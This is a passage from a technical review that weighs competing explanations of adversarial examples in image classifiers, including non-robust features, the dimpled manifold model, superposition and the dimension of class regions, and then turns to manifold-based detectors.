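They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. Changes of this size rarely fool such a network, so the images contained few effective perturbations and the new network learned the shapes instead. With fixed targets, it gave the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time and the true label only 5.8 per cent.

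Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain non-robust features, which also predict the class of natural images. They use this result to argue against Tanay and Griffin's idea that overfitting tilts the boundary, since a chance pattern in the training set wouldn't help classify new images. The objection doesn't apply to the other kind of tilting, in which the boundary follows a low-variance direction that helps separate the classes.

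The result also counts against leftover weights as the whole explanation. A perturbation along leftover weights points in a direction along which natural images don't vary. The new network could learn to use that direction from the altered images, but that wouldn't help it tell natural images apart.

### Could visible features have leaked in?

With random targets, the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features, the kind that people recognise. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Half the cats get the label "cat" and move to 1.1, while the rest get "dog" and move to 0.9. Dogs labelled "cat" move to −0.9, and those labelled "dog" move to −1.1. The images labelled "cat" then average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network that learns this slight difference will classify unmodified cats and dogs correctly,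 because their values of 1 and −1 are much further apart.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He took ten linear features from a robust linear model, whose robustness he could verify mathematically, and trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only those features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the unaltered test images. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. Against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3 per cent, leakage accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The share could be larger, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear model misses.

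With fixed targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81 per cent accuracy, below chance. All the cats are now labelled "dog", so a feature that shifts from 1 to 0.9 still points to the wrong answer. Leakage of these features therefore can't explain the 43.7 per cent, so the fixed version is the better evidence for non-robust features despite its lower accuracy.

### A boundary rebuilt around a shifted manifold

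Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically, in a version with two classes and every label swapped. Put the flat sheet from their cat and guacamole example at height 0, with the boundary a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole picture. Anything above the boundary counts as a cat. (Here ε is a distance to the boundary, not the attack limit.)

The attack moves each image a distance 2ε, half of it to reach the boundary and half to get well past it. The altered images form a warped surface, low where the cats were and high where the guacamole pictures were. The new network's boundary clings to this surface and then dimples by ε to fit the new labels:

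| | Original cats | Original guacamole |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the untouched image | 0 | 0 |
| Height of the original boundary there | −ε | +ε |
| Height of the altered image | −2ε | +2ε |
| New label | guacamole | cat |
| Height of the new boundary there | −ε | +ε |

The two boundaries coincide. An untouched cat at height 0 is above the new boundary, so the new network labels it correctly, even though every cat in its training data had the label "guacamole".

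This works only if the new dimples are shallow enough. If their depth is d, the new boundary passes under the cats at a height of −2ε + d, so an untouched cat is on the correct side only when d is less than 2ε. When d equals 2ε, the new boundary is a flat sheet at height 0. It separates all the altered images correctly without any dimples, but every untouched image lies on it, where the new network could do no better than chance.

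The flat sheet is a problem for the explanation because Shamir and colleagues argue elsewhere that networks tend to learn boundaries that bend gently. Their explanation works only if the boundary follows the rises and dips of the altered surface. They attribute clinging to the position of the data and dimpling to the labels, so they could reply that the boundary reaches the altered surface before the labels have much influence. One could test this by repeating their experiment with points on a sheet in a cube, moving the points up or down by 2ε and swapping the labels.

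### Ten classes, random targets and other architectures

With two classes, such as cat and guacamole, an image that leaves one class must enter the other, but with ten, leaving one class doesn't determine which class the image enters. In the version with fixed relabelling, the altered dogs are labelled "frog", and the only training images labelled "dog" are altered deer. An unaltered dog is only a small change away from the images labelled "frog". The geometry may explain why that change takes the image out of the "frog" region, but not why it so often takes the image into the "dog" region.

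On CIFAR-10, avoiding the shifted label explains only part of the new network's accuracy. The network avoided that label on 83.8 per cent of the test images. If it had chosen evenly among the other nine classes, it would have been right on about 11 per cent of those images, but it was right on 52 per cent.

Shamir and colleagues' only remark about several classes is that each pair has its own boundary and that the "up" directions of any two boundaries are roughly perpendicular. One could extend their explanation by adding that the direction toward "dog" is similar for all images, so the new network could learn it from the altered deer and use it on real dogs. That direction would be very close to what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature, because it would mark dogs across many images and a tiny change could reverse it.

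When the targets are random, neighbouring images move in different directions, so the altered images no longer form a single warped surface for the boundary to follow. The dimpled explanation gives no reason to expect better results from this change, yet accuracy rose from 43.7 to 63.3 per cent. Leaked robust features may account for part of the increase. The feature account predicts an increase because random labels remove the misleading link between shape and label.

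A change of architecture is less of a problem for the geometric explanation, because the altered images determine where the new boundary goes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a single ResNet-50, using fixed targets. Architectures that did better on the untouched test images were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The feature account predicts this link, since architectures that pick up the same fragile patterns should both learn from them and be fooled by them. The dimpled manifold model does not explain transfer.

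The success of other architectures also rules out the idea that the new network simply recovers the original network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues make this point in their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their paper. They accept that the new network may copy the original's features, which they say is their hypothesis.

### Perturbations that fool a network but teach nothing

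Nakkiran made adversarial examples that work on one network only. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different starting weights. Each PGD step pushed the image toward the target class for the first network while keeping the other ten confident in the true class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets:

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a freshly trained network | New network gives the true label | New network gives the shifted label |
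|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without transferable features, which refutes the strongest form of the feature account. Ilyas and colleagues, who had already allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes, reply that the result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, because these perturbations don't transfer to other networks and a new network can't learn the class from them.

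The result is at least as hard to reconcile with the dimpled explanation. Nakkiran's perturbations also move images across the attacked network's boundary, within the same size limits as ordinary PGD. If a new network could rebuild the boundary just from images that had crossed it, his images should have worked too. Leftover weights are a better explanation of this result than of the original experiment, since they come from one network's random initialization and another network wouldn't share them.

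The perturbations may still carry information about the class, however. Keeping ten networks confident in the true class could strengthen features of that class, which the new network would then associate with the shifted label. This would lower its accuracy on the true labels even if the perturbations also contained some features of the target class.

The ordinary PGD rows show that the original result depends on the settings. Under the L∞ limit, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so the visible objects had more influence than the perturbations. Nakkiran's L2 limit was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, yet accuracy on the true labels was about ten points lower than theirs. He also used a different network and 10 PGD steps instead of their 100, so the cause of the lower accuracy is unclear.

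Nakkiran's drawing of his method splits the gradient into an on-manifold part that carries features and an off-manifold part that is random. The method tries to step only along the off-manifold part. Shamir and colleagues instead link off-manifold directions to non-robust features and on-manifold directions to robust ones. Nakkiran doesn't measure the two parts. A direct test would use an estimated tangent plane to split ordinary PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, rescale both to the same length, and train a separate new network on each. If Nakkiran's drawing is right, only the on-manifold part should teach a new network to recognise untouched images. If Shamir and colleagues are right, the off-manifold part should be enough.

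In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a classifier that was fragile even though the data had neither non-robust features nor a thin manifold. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise on every pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. The noise varies independently in every pixel, so the codimension is zero. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly even if each pixel moves by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. After a single epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust, so overfitting explains its fragility and neither account does.

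### Perturbations added to noise

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) argues, contrary to the usual view, that a universal perturbation (one that works on many images) contains the dominant features and that the images act like noise added to it. If so, a network should still be able to learn about the classes from perturbations when the underlying images are meaningless.

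Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, tried this by adding perturbations to uniform random noise. The noise contains no objects, so nothing in the background can give the class away. The table shows accuracy on untouched test images for L2 perturbations:

| Dataset | On natural images, random targets | On natural images, fixed targets | On noise, random targets |
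|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The new MNIST network did almost three times as well as guessing, although it was not trained on any digits. This is hard to explain with a boundary rebuilt around a shifted manifold, because noise images are far from the manifold of digits. On CIFAR-10, however, the new network did no better than chance, which is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations carry class features whatever image they are added to. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs may differ too much for a network to apply what it learns from one to the other.

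Training on perturbations limited to a few pixels also worked in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 54.9 per cent accuracy with random targets and 16.8 per cent with fixed ones. On MNIST with fixed targets, accuracy was only 0.71 per cent, so the new network had learned almost nothing but the shapes of the digits.

### Why a perturbation might contain the training images

Kumano and colleagues also explain how a perturbation could come to contain class features. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes. It starts from an earlier theorem about N training images x₁, …, x_N that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If training continues indefinitely, the network classifies any input z by the sign of

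Σ λᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · z)

where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and λᵢ is a positive weight. The gradient of this score is Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. A perturbation along the gradient is therefore a faint overlay of the whole training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. It can look like noise and still contain the features of both classes.

The score of a new network trained on the altered images has two parts, one from the mislabelled images and one from the perturbations. When the targets are random, the images' contributions mostly cancel out, while the perturbations' contributions add up. For a test image that weakly resembles all the training images, the theory implies that the perturbation part is at least about √N times the image part, ignoring constants. With enough images, the new network agrees with the original one except on inputs that closely resemble a few of the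 training images. These exceptions disappear when the perturbations are added to noise.

The theory is harder to apply when the targets are fixed, because the mislabelled images no longer cancel out. Kumano and colleagues handle that case by also assuming that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to establish.

The requirement that images be nearly perpendicular is also very strict. If N images all have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be below 1/(3N), or about 0.0003 for a thousand images. Photographs have only non-negative pixel values, so two of them are almost never that close to perpendicular. Neighbouring points on a densely sampled manifold lie in nearly the same direction, so the theory doesn't cover them either.

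In this theory, a perturbation is a weighted sum of training images, so if the images lie in a flat subspace, the perturbation does too. Perturbations can therefore carry class features without leaving the manifold. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, proves a related result for any data distribution. If learning from perturbations works whether or not the data lie on a thin manifold, its success is not evidence for or against such a manifold.

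One of their experiments also weakens the usual interpretation of the relabelling result. They gave random labels to random noise, trained a network on it, and added perturbations made for that network to fresh noise. A new network trained on 10,000 of these altered images, each with 10,000 values, reproduced 99 per cent of the original labels. Because those labels were random, the classes had no features to find, and the perturbations instead carried a rule that the original network had memorised.

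If a new network can learn from perturbations, they carry information about the original network, but not necessarily about the natural world. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that they carry information about the natural world, because the new network did well on test images that the original hadn't trained on. This fits the feature account, but it would also follow if the new network had copied the original's boundary, as in the dimpled explanation.

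How useful non-robust features are may depend on the learning method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues report that they are much less useful to methods that learn without labels than to ordinary supervised training. If the features reflected the structure of the images themselves, one would expect them to help both.

### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

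Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took another training image at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way, just before its output layer. The adjusted image got the first image's label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples:

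| Training | Unaltered test images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images adjusted with an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images adjusted with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust, but still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Neither the ambient dimension nor the training method changed, so a purely geometric account has to explain the improvement some other way.

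The adjustments could produce robustness by scattering the images in many new directions, which would thicken the manifold as noise training does. The control images count against this, because they went through the same procedure and training on them gave no robustness. But Ilyas and colleagues note that the control images tended to look like the ones they started from, so they may have moved less. A fairer control would match the distance the images moved.

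### Overlapping features

The superposition account allows for both teachable and unteachable perturbations. Activating one feature partly activates those that overlap with it, but under the definition in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the overlaps are small enough that the network can still use each feature.

A simple model shows how an attacker could exploit the overlaps. Suppose that a layer with D dimensions represents m + 1 features in random directions, and that each feature has its own input pattern of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/D. The squared length of the gradient of one feature's activation is then about 1 + m/D, where the 1 comes from the feature's own pattern and the m/D from all the others. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the total is about 11.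 The smallest perturbation that activates the feature is then shorter by a factor of about 3.3 than it would be without overlaps, and the feature's own pattern accounts for only 9 per cent of the perturbation's squared length.

A new network could learn from that 9 per cent, because the pattern marks the target class. It could learn from the other 91 per cent only if its features overlapped in the same way as the original network's. Nakkiran's method would suppress whatever the networks share and leave the overlaps specific to the attacked network. This simple model is therefore consistent with both experiments, though neither tests it. Gorton and Lewis say that superposition can explain transfer between networks, among other phenomena. That explanation would require independently trained networks to have similar overlaps.

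The paper supports the superposition account with three experiments. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and making the models more robust through adversarial training reduced superposition. The ResNet18 experiment tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The paper concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

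The toy-model experiments test the causal claim by changing superposition directly. The ResNet18 experiment doesn't, because adversarial training changes many things about a network, and lower superposition might be a side effect of greater robustness. The missing experiment is to reduce superposition in a full-sized image network without adversarial training and measure whether the network becomes harder to fool. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations from that network would show whether a larger share of each perturbation had become teachable, as the simple model predicts.

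## From noise to a class: the size of the regions that networks assign to a class

Whereas the manifold accounts start from the shape of the data, Salvatore and colleagues start from the network and ask how large a region of image space it assigns to each class. They conclude that the region for "cat" extends through nearly the whole space and consists mostly of images in which nobody would see a cat. If so, a photograph of a dog would be very close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

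They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class. The term has an older meaning in neuroscience. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) use it in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* for the responses of a population of neurons to one object seen in different positions and sizes.

The proposal competes with the manifold accounts because it doesn't rely on the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues object that adversarial examples can't all come from leaving the manifold, since Stutz and colleagues also found them on it. A large enough class region would come close to images both on and off the manifold.

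### Climbing from noise

For CIFAR-10 networks, an image belongs to the region if the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. Salvatore and colleagues sample the region as follows:

1. They draw each of the 3,072 values at random between 0 and 1, which gives coloured static.
2. They change the values slightly in the direction that raises the logarithm of the class's probability.
3. They reset any value that has gone below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit.
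4. They repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 0.9, then keep the image and record its distance from the starting point.
5. They collect up to a million such images for a class and estimate their dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method.

This is a targeted attack that starts from noise and does not limit the size of the perturbation. They also applied it to ImageNet networks, with a threshold of 0.8, and to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors and compares their directions. Its region for a text contains every image whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's vector.

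| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images | Two nearest neighbours, network's region | Two nearest neighbours, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 20 |
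| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". They mean that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people wouldn't put in it.

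Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP with a meaningless prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had the same estimated dimension as the regions for real scenes, and the images from both looked like static. They see this as further misalignment. But if the estimate is the same for a meaningless string and "a photo of a bedroom", we can learn little from it about how CLIP represents bedrooms. The similarity threshold of 0.6 is also a problem, because natural images typically reach only about 0.3 with a prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. CLIP's region for a simple prompt therefore probably contains hardly any of the photographs it is compared with.

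### How dimension could bring a region close

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point in the n-dimensional cube of possible images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre have independent random values between 0 and 1, and the squared difference between two such values averages 1/6. The second term matters when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the directions along which it does extend.

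They chose radii between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has roughly the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's region. This makes R about 19.3. For n = 3,072 and d = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509, close to the average of 512 between two random images. For d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, so the squared distance is about 13.

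The formula underestimates the distance when d is large, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere without accounting for its short axes. At full dimension it gives a squared distance of 11, whereas Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with those radii gives about 51. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack can move an image by at most 1.74. The model shows why distance might fall as dimension rises, but the attack still couldn't move a typical image into the model's full-dimensional region.

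High dimension also isn't enough to bring the region close. If d is 3,060 but R is only 1, the formula gives a squared distance of 468, almost as far as another random image. The participation ratio is the same for this small ellipsoid as for the large one, because shrinking all the radii by the same factor doesn't change it.

A region can also be close to every image without having much volume. A flat 3,060-dimensional sheet that extends far enough would pass within about 1.4 of a typical image but have no volume in the full space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the region's volume only by approximating it as an ellipsoid, so their use of "exponentially" depends on that approximation.

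### What the estimates describe

A network's probabilities change continuously as the pixel values change. If an image gets a probability of 0.95, every image close enough to it gets more than 0.9. Each image in the region therefore has a small ball around it in which every image within the brightness range also belongs to the region. This makes the region an open set, with the full 3,072 dimensions unless it is empty.

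This is true of both the ordinary network and the most robust one. The figures of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how the sampled images are spread out, not the dimensions of the two regions. That spread depends on where the climb begins and how far it goes.

For the ordinary network, the starting noise explains almost the whole figure. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. The estimate is slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) derives a correction for this known bias. At ImageNet's size, a million noise images would have an estimated ratio of about 130,800, which is consistent with the figure of over 130,000 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Salvatore and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound.

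For the networks with the highest estimated dimensions, the climb barely moves the images, so the end points are still nearly noise and get similar scores to noise. Suppose that the climb shifted the images by random amounts along the same ten directions. If the average squared distance were 1, the end points would have a participation ratio of about 3,058. If it were 300, the ratio would be about 34. A high ratio may therefore mean only that the climb was short.

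An informal replication, posted on a blog in 2026, supports this reading. Its author started from images that were each a single colour, instead of from noise, and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Three numbers specify a colour, so a varied set of such images would already have a participation ratio of about 3. The blogger offers the result as evidence that the method depends on an arbitrary choice, and doesn't believe that the region is really three-dimensional. The code is public, but no reviewer has checked the work.

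Starting from photographs should give a different participation ratio again. Salvatore and colleagues began some climbs at photographs to check that distances from noise are a good guide to distances from photographs. For the "truck" class, the two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and photographs were consistently slightly closer to the region. They report only distances for these climbs, but an ordinary network's end points would still be nearly natural images, so their participation ratio should be about 10. The participation ratio for a single network's "truck" region could therefore be 3, 10 or 3,060, depending on the starting images.

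Salvatore and colleagues also count different kinds of images for networks and people. For networks, they consider every image that passes the threshold, but for people they count only natural photographs. People still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they would call cats also extends in every direction. When the blogger surrounded recognisable objects with strong noise, both estimators gave a dimension of about 250, the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks. The match is probably a coincidence, because the figure depends on how much noise one adds. A fairer comparison would show people and networks the same altered images and estimate the dimension of the set that each assigns to a class.

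### The two predictions on 18 networks

If large class regions cause fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and lower-dimensional regions should be farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70 per cent.

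Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250 as robust accuracy rose. The average squared distance from noise to the region was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends among ImageNet networks. The distances are upper bounds, since gradient ascent may not find the nearest image in the region.

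The two results aren't independent, however. If a network's output changes slowly as the pixels change, an attacker has to move a photograph farther to fool it, and the climb from noise has to be longer too. In the ten-direction example, a longer climb was enough to reduce the participation ratio from 3,058 to 34. Robust accuracy, distance and participation ratio could therefore all reflect the steepness of the network's output. Leftover weights and non-robust features would also make the output steep, so these accounts predict similar correlations.

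For the same reason, one of Salvatore and colleagues' arguments against the non-robust-feature account is unconvincing. They argue that robust networks compress the whole class region, whereas a network that merely ignored certain fragile patterns would not. But ignoring those patterns would also require larger changes during the climb, which could reduce the participation ratio across the whole sample.

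The fixed threshold probably makes the difference between networks look larger than it is. Robust networks typically have a confidence of 60 to 70 per cent on test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have 95 per cent or more. At a threshold of 0.9, a robust network's region leaves out many of the photographs the network gets right, and the climb has to continue well beyond the network's usual confidence. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on test photographs would be fairer.

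The sampling also varied between networks. Some climbs, mostly on the more robust networks, needed added noise or momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) to reach the threshold. The climb failed altogether for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with obscured gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

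Results for individual classes show that the relationship is far from one-to-one. One network with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy had participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become much more robust while at least one of its class regions still has a participation ratio close to the maximum.

At the other end of the range, the network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A short climb from noise can't explain those images, but they fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients look more meaningful after robust training.

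Even so, the sampled images were statistically unlike photographs. The directions in which they varied most aligned with those of natural images only slightly better than chance. Photographs have much more contrast in broad shapes than in fine detail. The samples moved toward this pattern as robustness rose but never reached it. Samples from the ordinary network had about equal contrast at every scale, like the starting noise.

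### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

Fort and Ganguli had already worked together on a different way of measuring class regions. In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. More generally, two flat surfaces in n dimensions usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least n. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this fact to estimate a region's size:

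1. They take a training image from another class and lay a random flat slice of dimension d through it.
2. They search within the slice for an image that the network assigns to the target class.
3. They repeat this for different values of d and find the smallest at which the search typically reaches 50 per cent confidence.
4. They subtract that value from 3,072 to get the region's effective dimension.

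For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so all the estimates exceeded 3,000. This result doesn't depend on starting from noise, and it is better evidence than the participation ratio that class regions are very extensive. The method measures how wide a region looks from the starting image, but it doesn't show that the region is close, because the search has no size limit.

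Fort and colleagues found that more robust networks had higher-dimensional regions, the reverse of the 2026 result. They measured robustness to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and to 15 kinds of image corruption in many networks with different widths and training settings. Wider networks and larger training sets also gave higher dimensions, while training on shuffled labels gave lower ones. The exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved performance but lowered the dimension.

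The two studies could both be right. The 2022 networks were not adversarially trained, a network can resist random noise but remain fragile under attack, and the measures of dimension differ. But the direction of the correlation evidently depends on the networks and the kind of robustness compared, and Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss the earlier result. Applying the slicing method to their 18 networks would show whether the new trend also appears with a measure that starts from photographs.

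The studies also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, whereas the 2026 figure is about 10. At 260, natural images would already match the regions of the most robust networks. But 260 can't be right under the usual definition, because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most about 121.

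### Would shrinking the region make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become robust unless its class regions become nearly as low-dimensional as human ones, but a correlation across 18 networks can't establish this. Seventeen of them were trained to be robust, and such training changes the size of a network's weights, the patterns it uses and how confident it usually is. Any of these changes could affect both robust accuracy and the participation ratio.

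Comparing classes within one network would remove the differences in training. The estimated dimension varies considerably between classes. If a large region makes a class easy to reach, attacks on the same photographs should need smaller perturbations when they target a high-dimensional class than when they target a low-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues don't test this, because they compare each class's dimension only with the robust accuracy of the whole network.

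A causal test would change the region directly. As Li and colleagues argued about other suspected causes, it should do so in both directions:

- **Enlarging a region.** Take a robust network and train it further to label coloured static as "cat", while keeping its answers on and around photographs the same. Climbs toward "cat" would then end almost immediately, and the participation ratio would rise to about 3,063. If robust accuracy stayed the same, a high participation ratio would not be enough to make a network fragile.
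- **Shrinking a region.** Take an ordinary network and train it to have low confidence in every class on static and on images close to static. The climb would have to go farther, which should lower the participation ratio. If attacks on photographs still succeeded as easily as before, a lower ratio would not be enough to make a network robust.

The first outcome seems likely, because static is so far from any photograph that a network could treat the two quite differently. Salvatore and colleagues could reply that only the parts of a region near photographs matter, but then the dimension of the whole region would add little to the explanation, because robust accuracy already measures how close those parts come to the photographs.

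### The dimension of the data

Older research relates vulnerability to the dimension of the data. Amsaleg and colleagues argued in 2017 and 2020 that attacks become easier as the local intrinsic dimension rises. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (Furon, 2020) restates and corrects their result for nearest neighbour search, which ranks stored items by their distance from a query.

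Suppose that an item ranks 100th and an attacker wants to move it into the top 10. The most efficient way is to move it straight toward the query until it is as close as the item now in 10th place. If the local dimension is ℓ, the attacker has to cover roughly this fraction of the distance:

1 − (10/100)^(1/ℓ)

The fraction is 37 per cent for ℓ = 5 and 7 per cent for ℓ = 30. In high dimensions, the 10th and 100th neighbours are at almost the same distance, so a small relative change can reorder them.

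Amsaleg and colleagues had stated that any move larger than this fraction is certain to succeed. Furon shows that such a move succeeds only with some probability, and derives the distribution of the required distance. The predicted distribution closely matched the data in six large collections, including image features from ImageNet and CIFAR, where ℓ was often above 30. However, Furon calculated the required moves from distances between items and didn't attack a working system. The result also concerns rankings and doesn't carry over directly to a trained classifier.

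In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, raising the data's intrinsic dimension while holding the ambient dimension fixed made neural networks more robust. Both results can be correct, because one depends on the spacing between stored items and the other on how a trained network responds off the data manifold. The claim that high dimension makes systems vulnerable can therefore be tested only if we specify which dimension and which system we mean.

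### Tests on text

Nobody appears to have measured the class regions of a language model in this way. Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work, but they expect that exponentially many meaningless sequences lead a language model to predict a given next word with high probability. The closest test on text is probably Furon's, since two of its six collections contain vectors that represent documents and queries from web search. The local dimension in these two collections was often below 5, much lower than for the ImageNet and CIFAR features, but the test again concerned rankings.

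The method would also need changes to work on text. Words are discrete, so a climb can't alter a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount, and a sentence has no small ball of other sentences around it. An experimenter could climb through the continuous vectors that a language model uses to represent words, but most points in that space don't correspond to any word. To avoid this problem, the experimenter could count how many random word sequences need only one or two substitutions to reach a given prediction, which would measure the number of such inputs directly.

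## Defences and detectors built on the manifold idea, read as tests

If adversarial examples are errors caused by leaving the data manifold, two kinds of defence should work. A detector could estimate an input's distance from the manifold and reject inputs that are too far away. A purifier could move the input back to the manifold before an ordinary classifier labels it. Researchers built such systems to protect classifiers, but the results also test the explanation. Detection relies on the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and purification relies on the claim that leaving it causes the errors.

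Suppose the original image lies on the manifold, an attack moves it by at most ε, and a perfect purifier then moves the altered image to the nearest point on the manifold. That point can't be farther from the altered image than the original is, so it is within ε of the altered image and within 2ε of the original. Even a perfect purifier can therefore leave an on-manifold change of up to 2ε, and whether the classifier then gives the right answer depends entirely on how robust it is along the manifold.

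### Detecting the departure

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume outright that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Their detector compares images by the activations of the network's last hidden layer, φ(x), and not by their pixels. If the network assigns image x to class t, the density score is

Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and σ sets how close a training image must be to count. The detector also runs the network 50 times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. A simple statistical model combines the two scores.

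The detector had to distinguish adversarial examples from unaltered images and from images with random noise of comparable size. Feinman and colleagues report that it ranked a randomly chosen adversarial example above a randomly chosen harmless image 92.6 per cent of the time on MNIST, 85.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 per cent on SVHN. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of an image had a lower density score than a noisy control version in 70 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the attack. But this is weak evidence for the location claim, because the score is computed from the internal activations of the network under attack. Attacks are designed to change those activations, and they change them much more than random noise of the same size does.

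A low score may also reflect a wrong label rather than a departure from the manifold. If the network classifies a dog as a frog, the detector compares the dog with training frogs. Feinman and colleagues perturbed only images that the network had classified correctly. Also scoring the natural test images that the network misclassifies would help separate the two explanations, because those images lie on the manifold whatever label they get.

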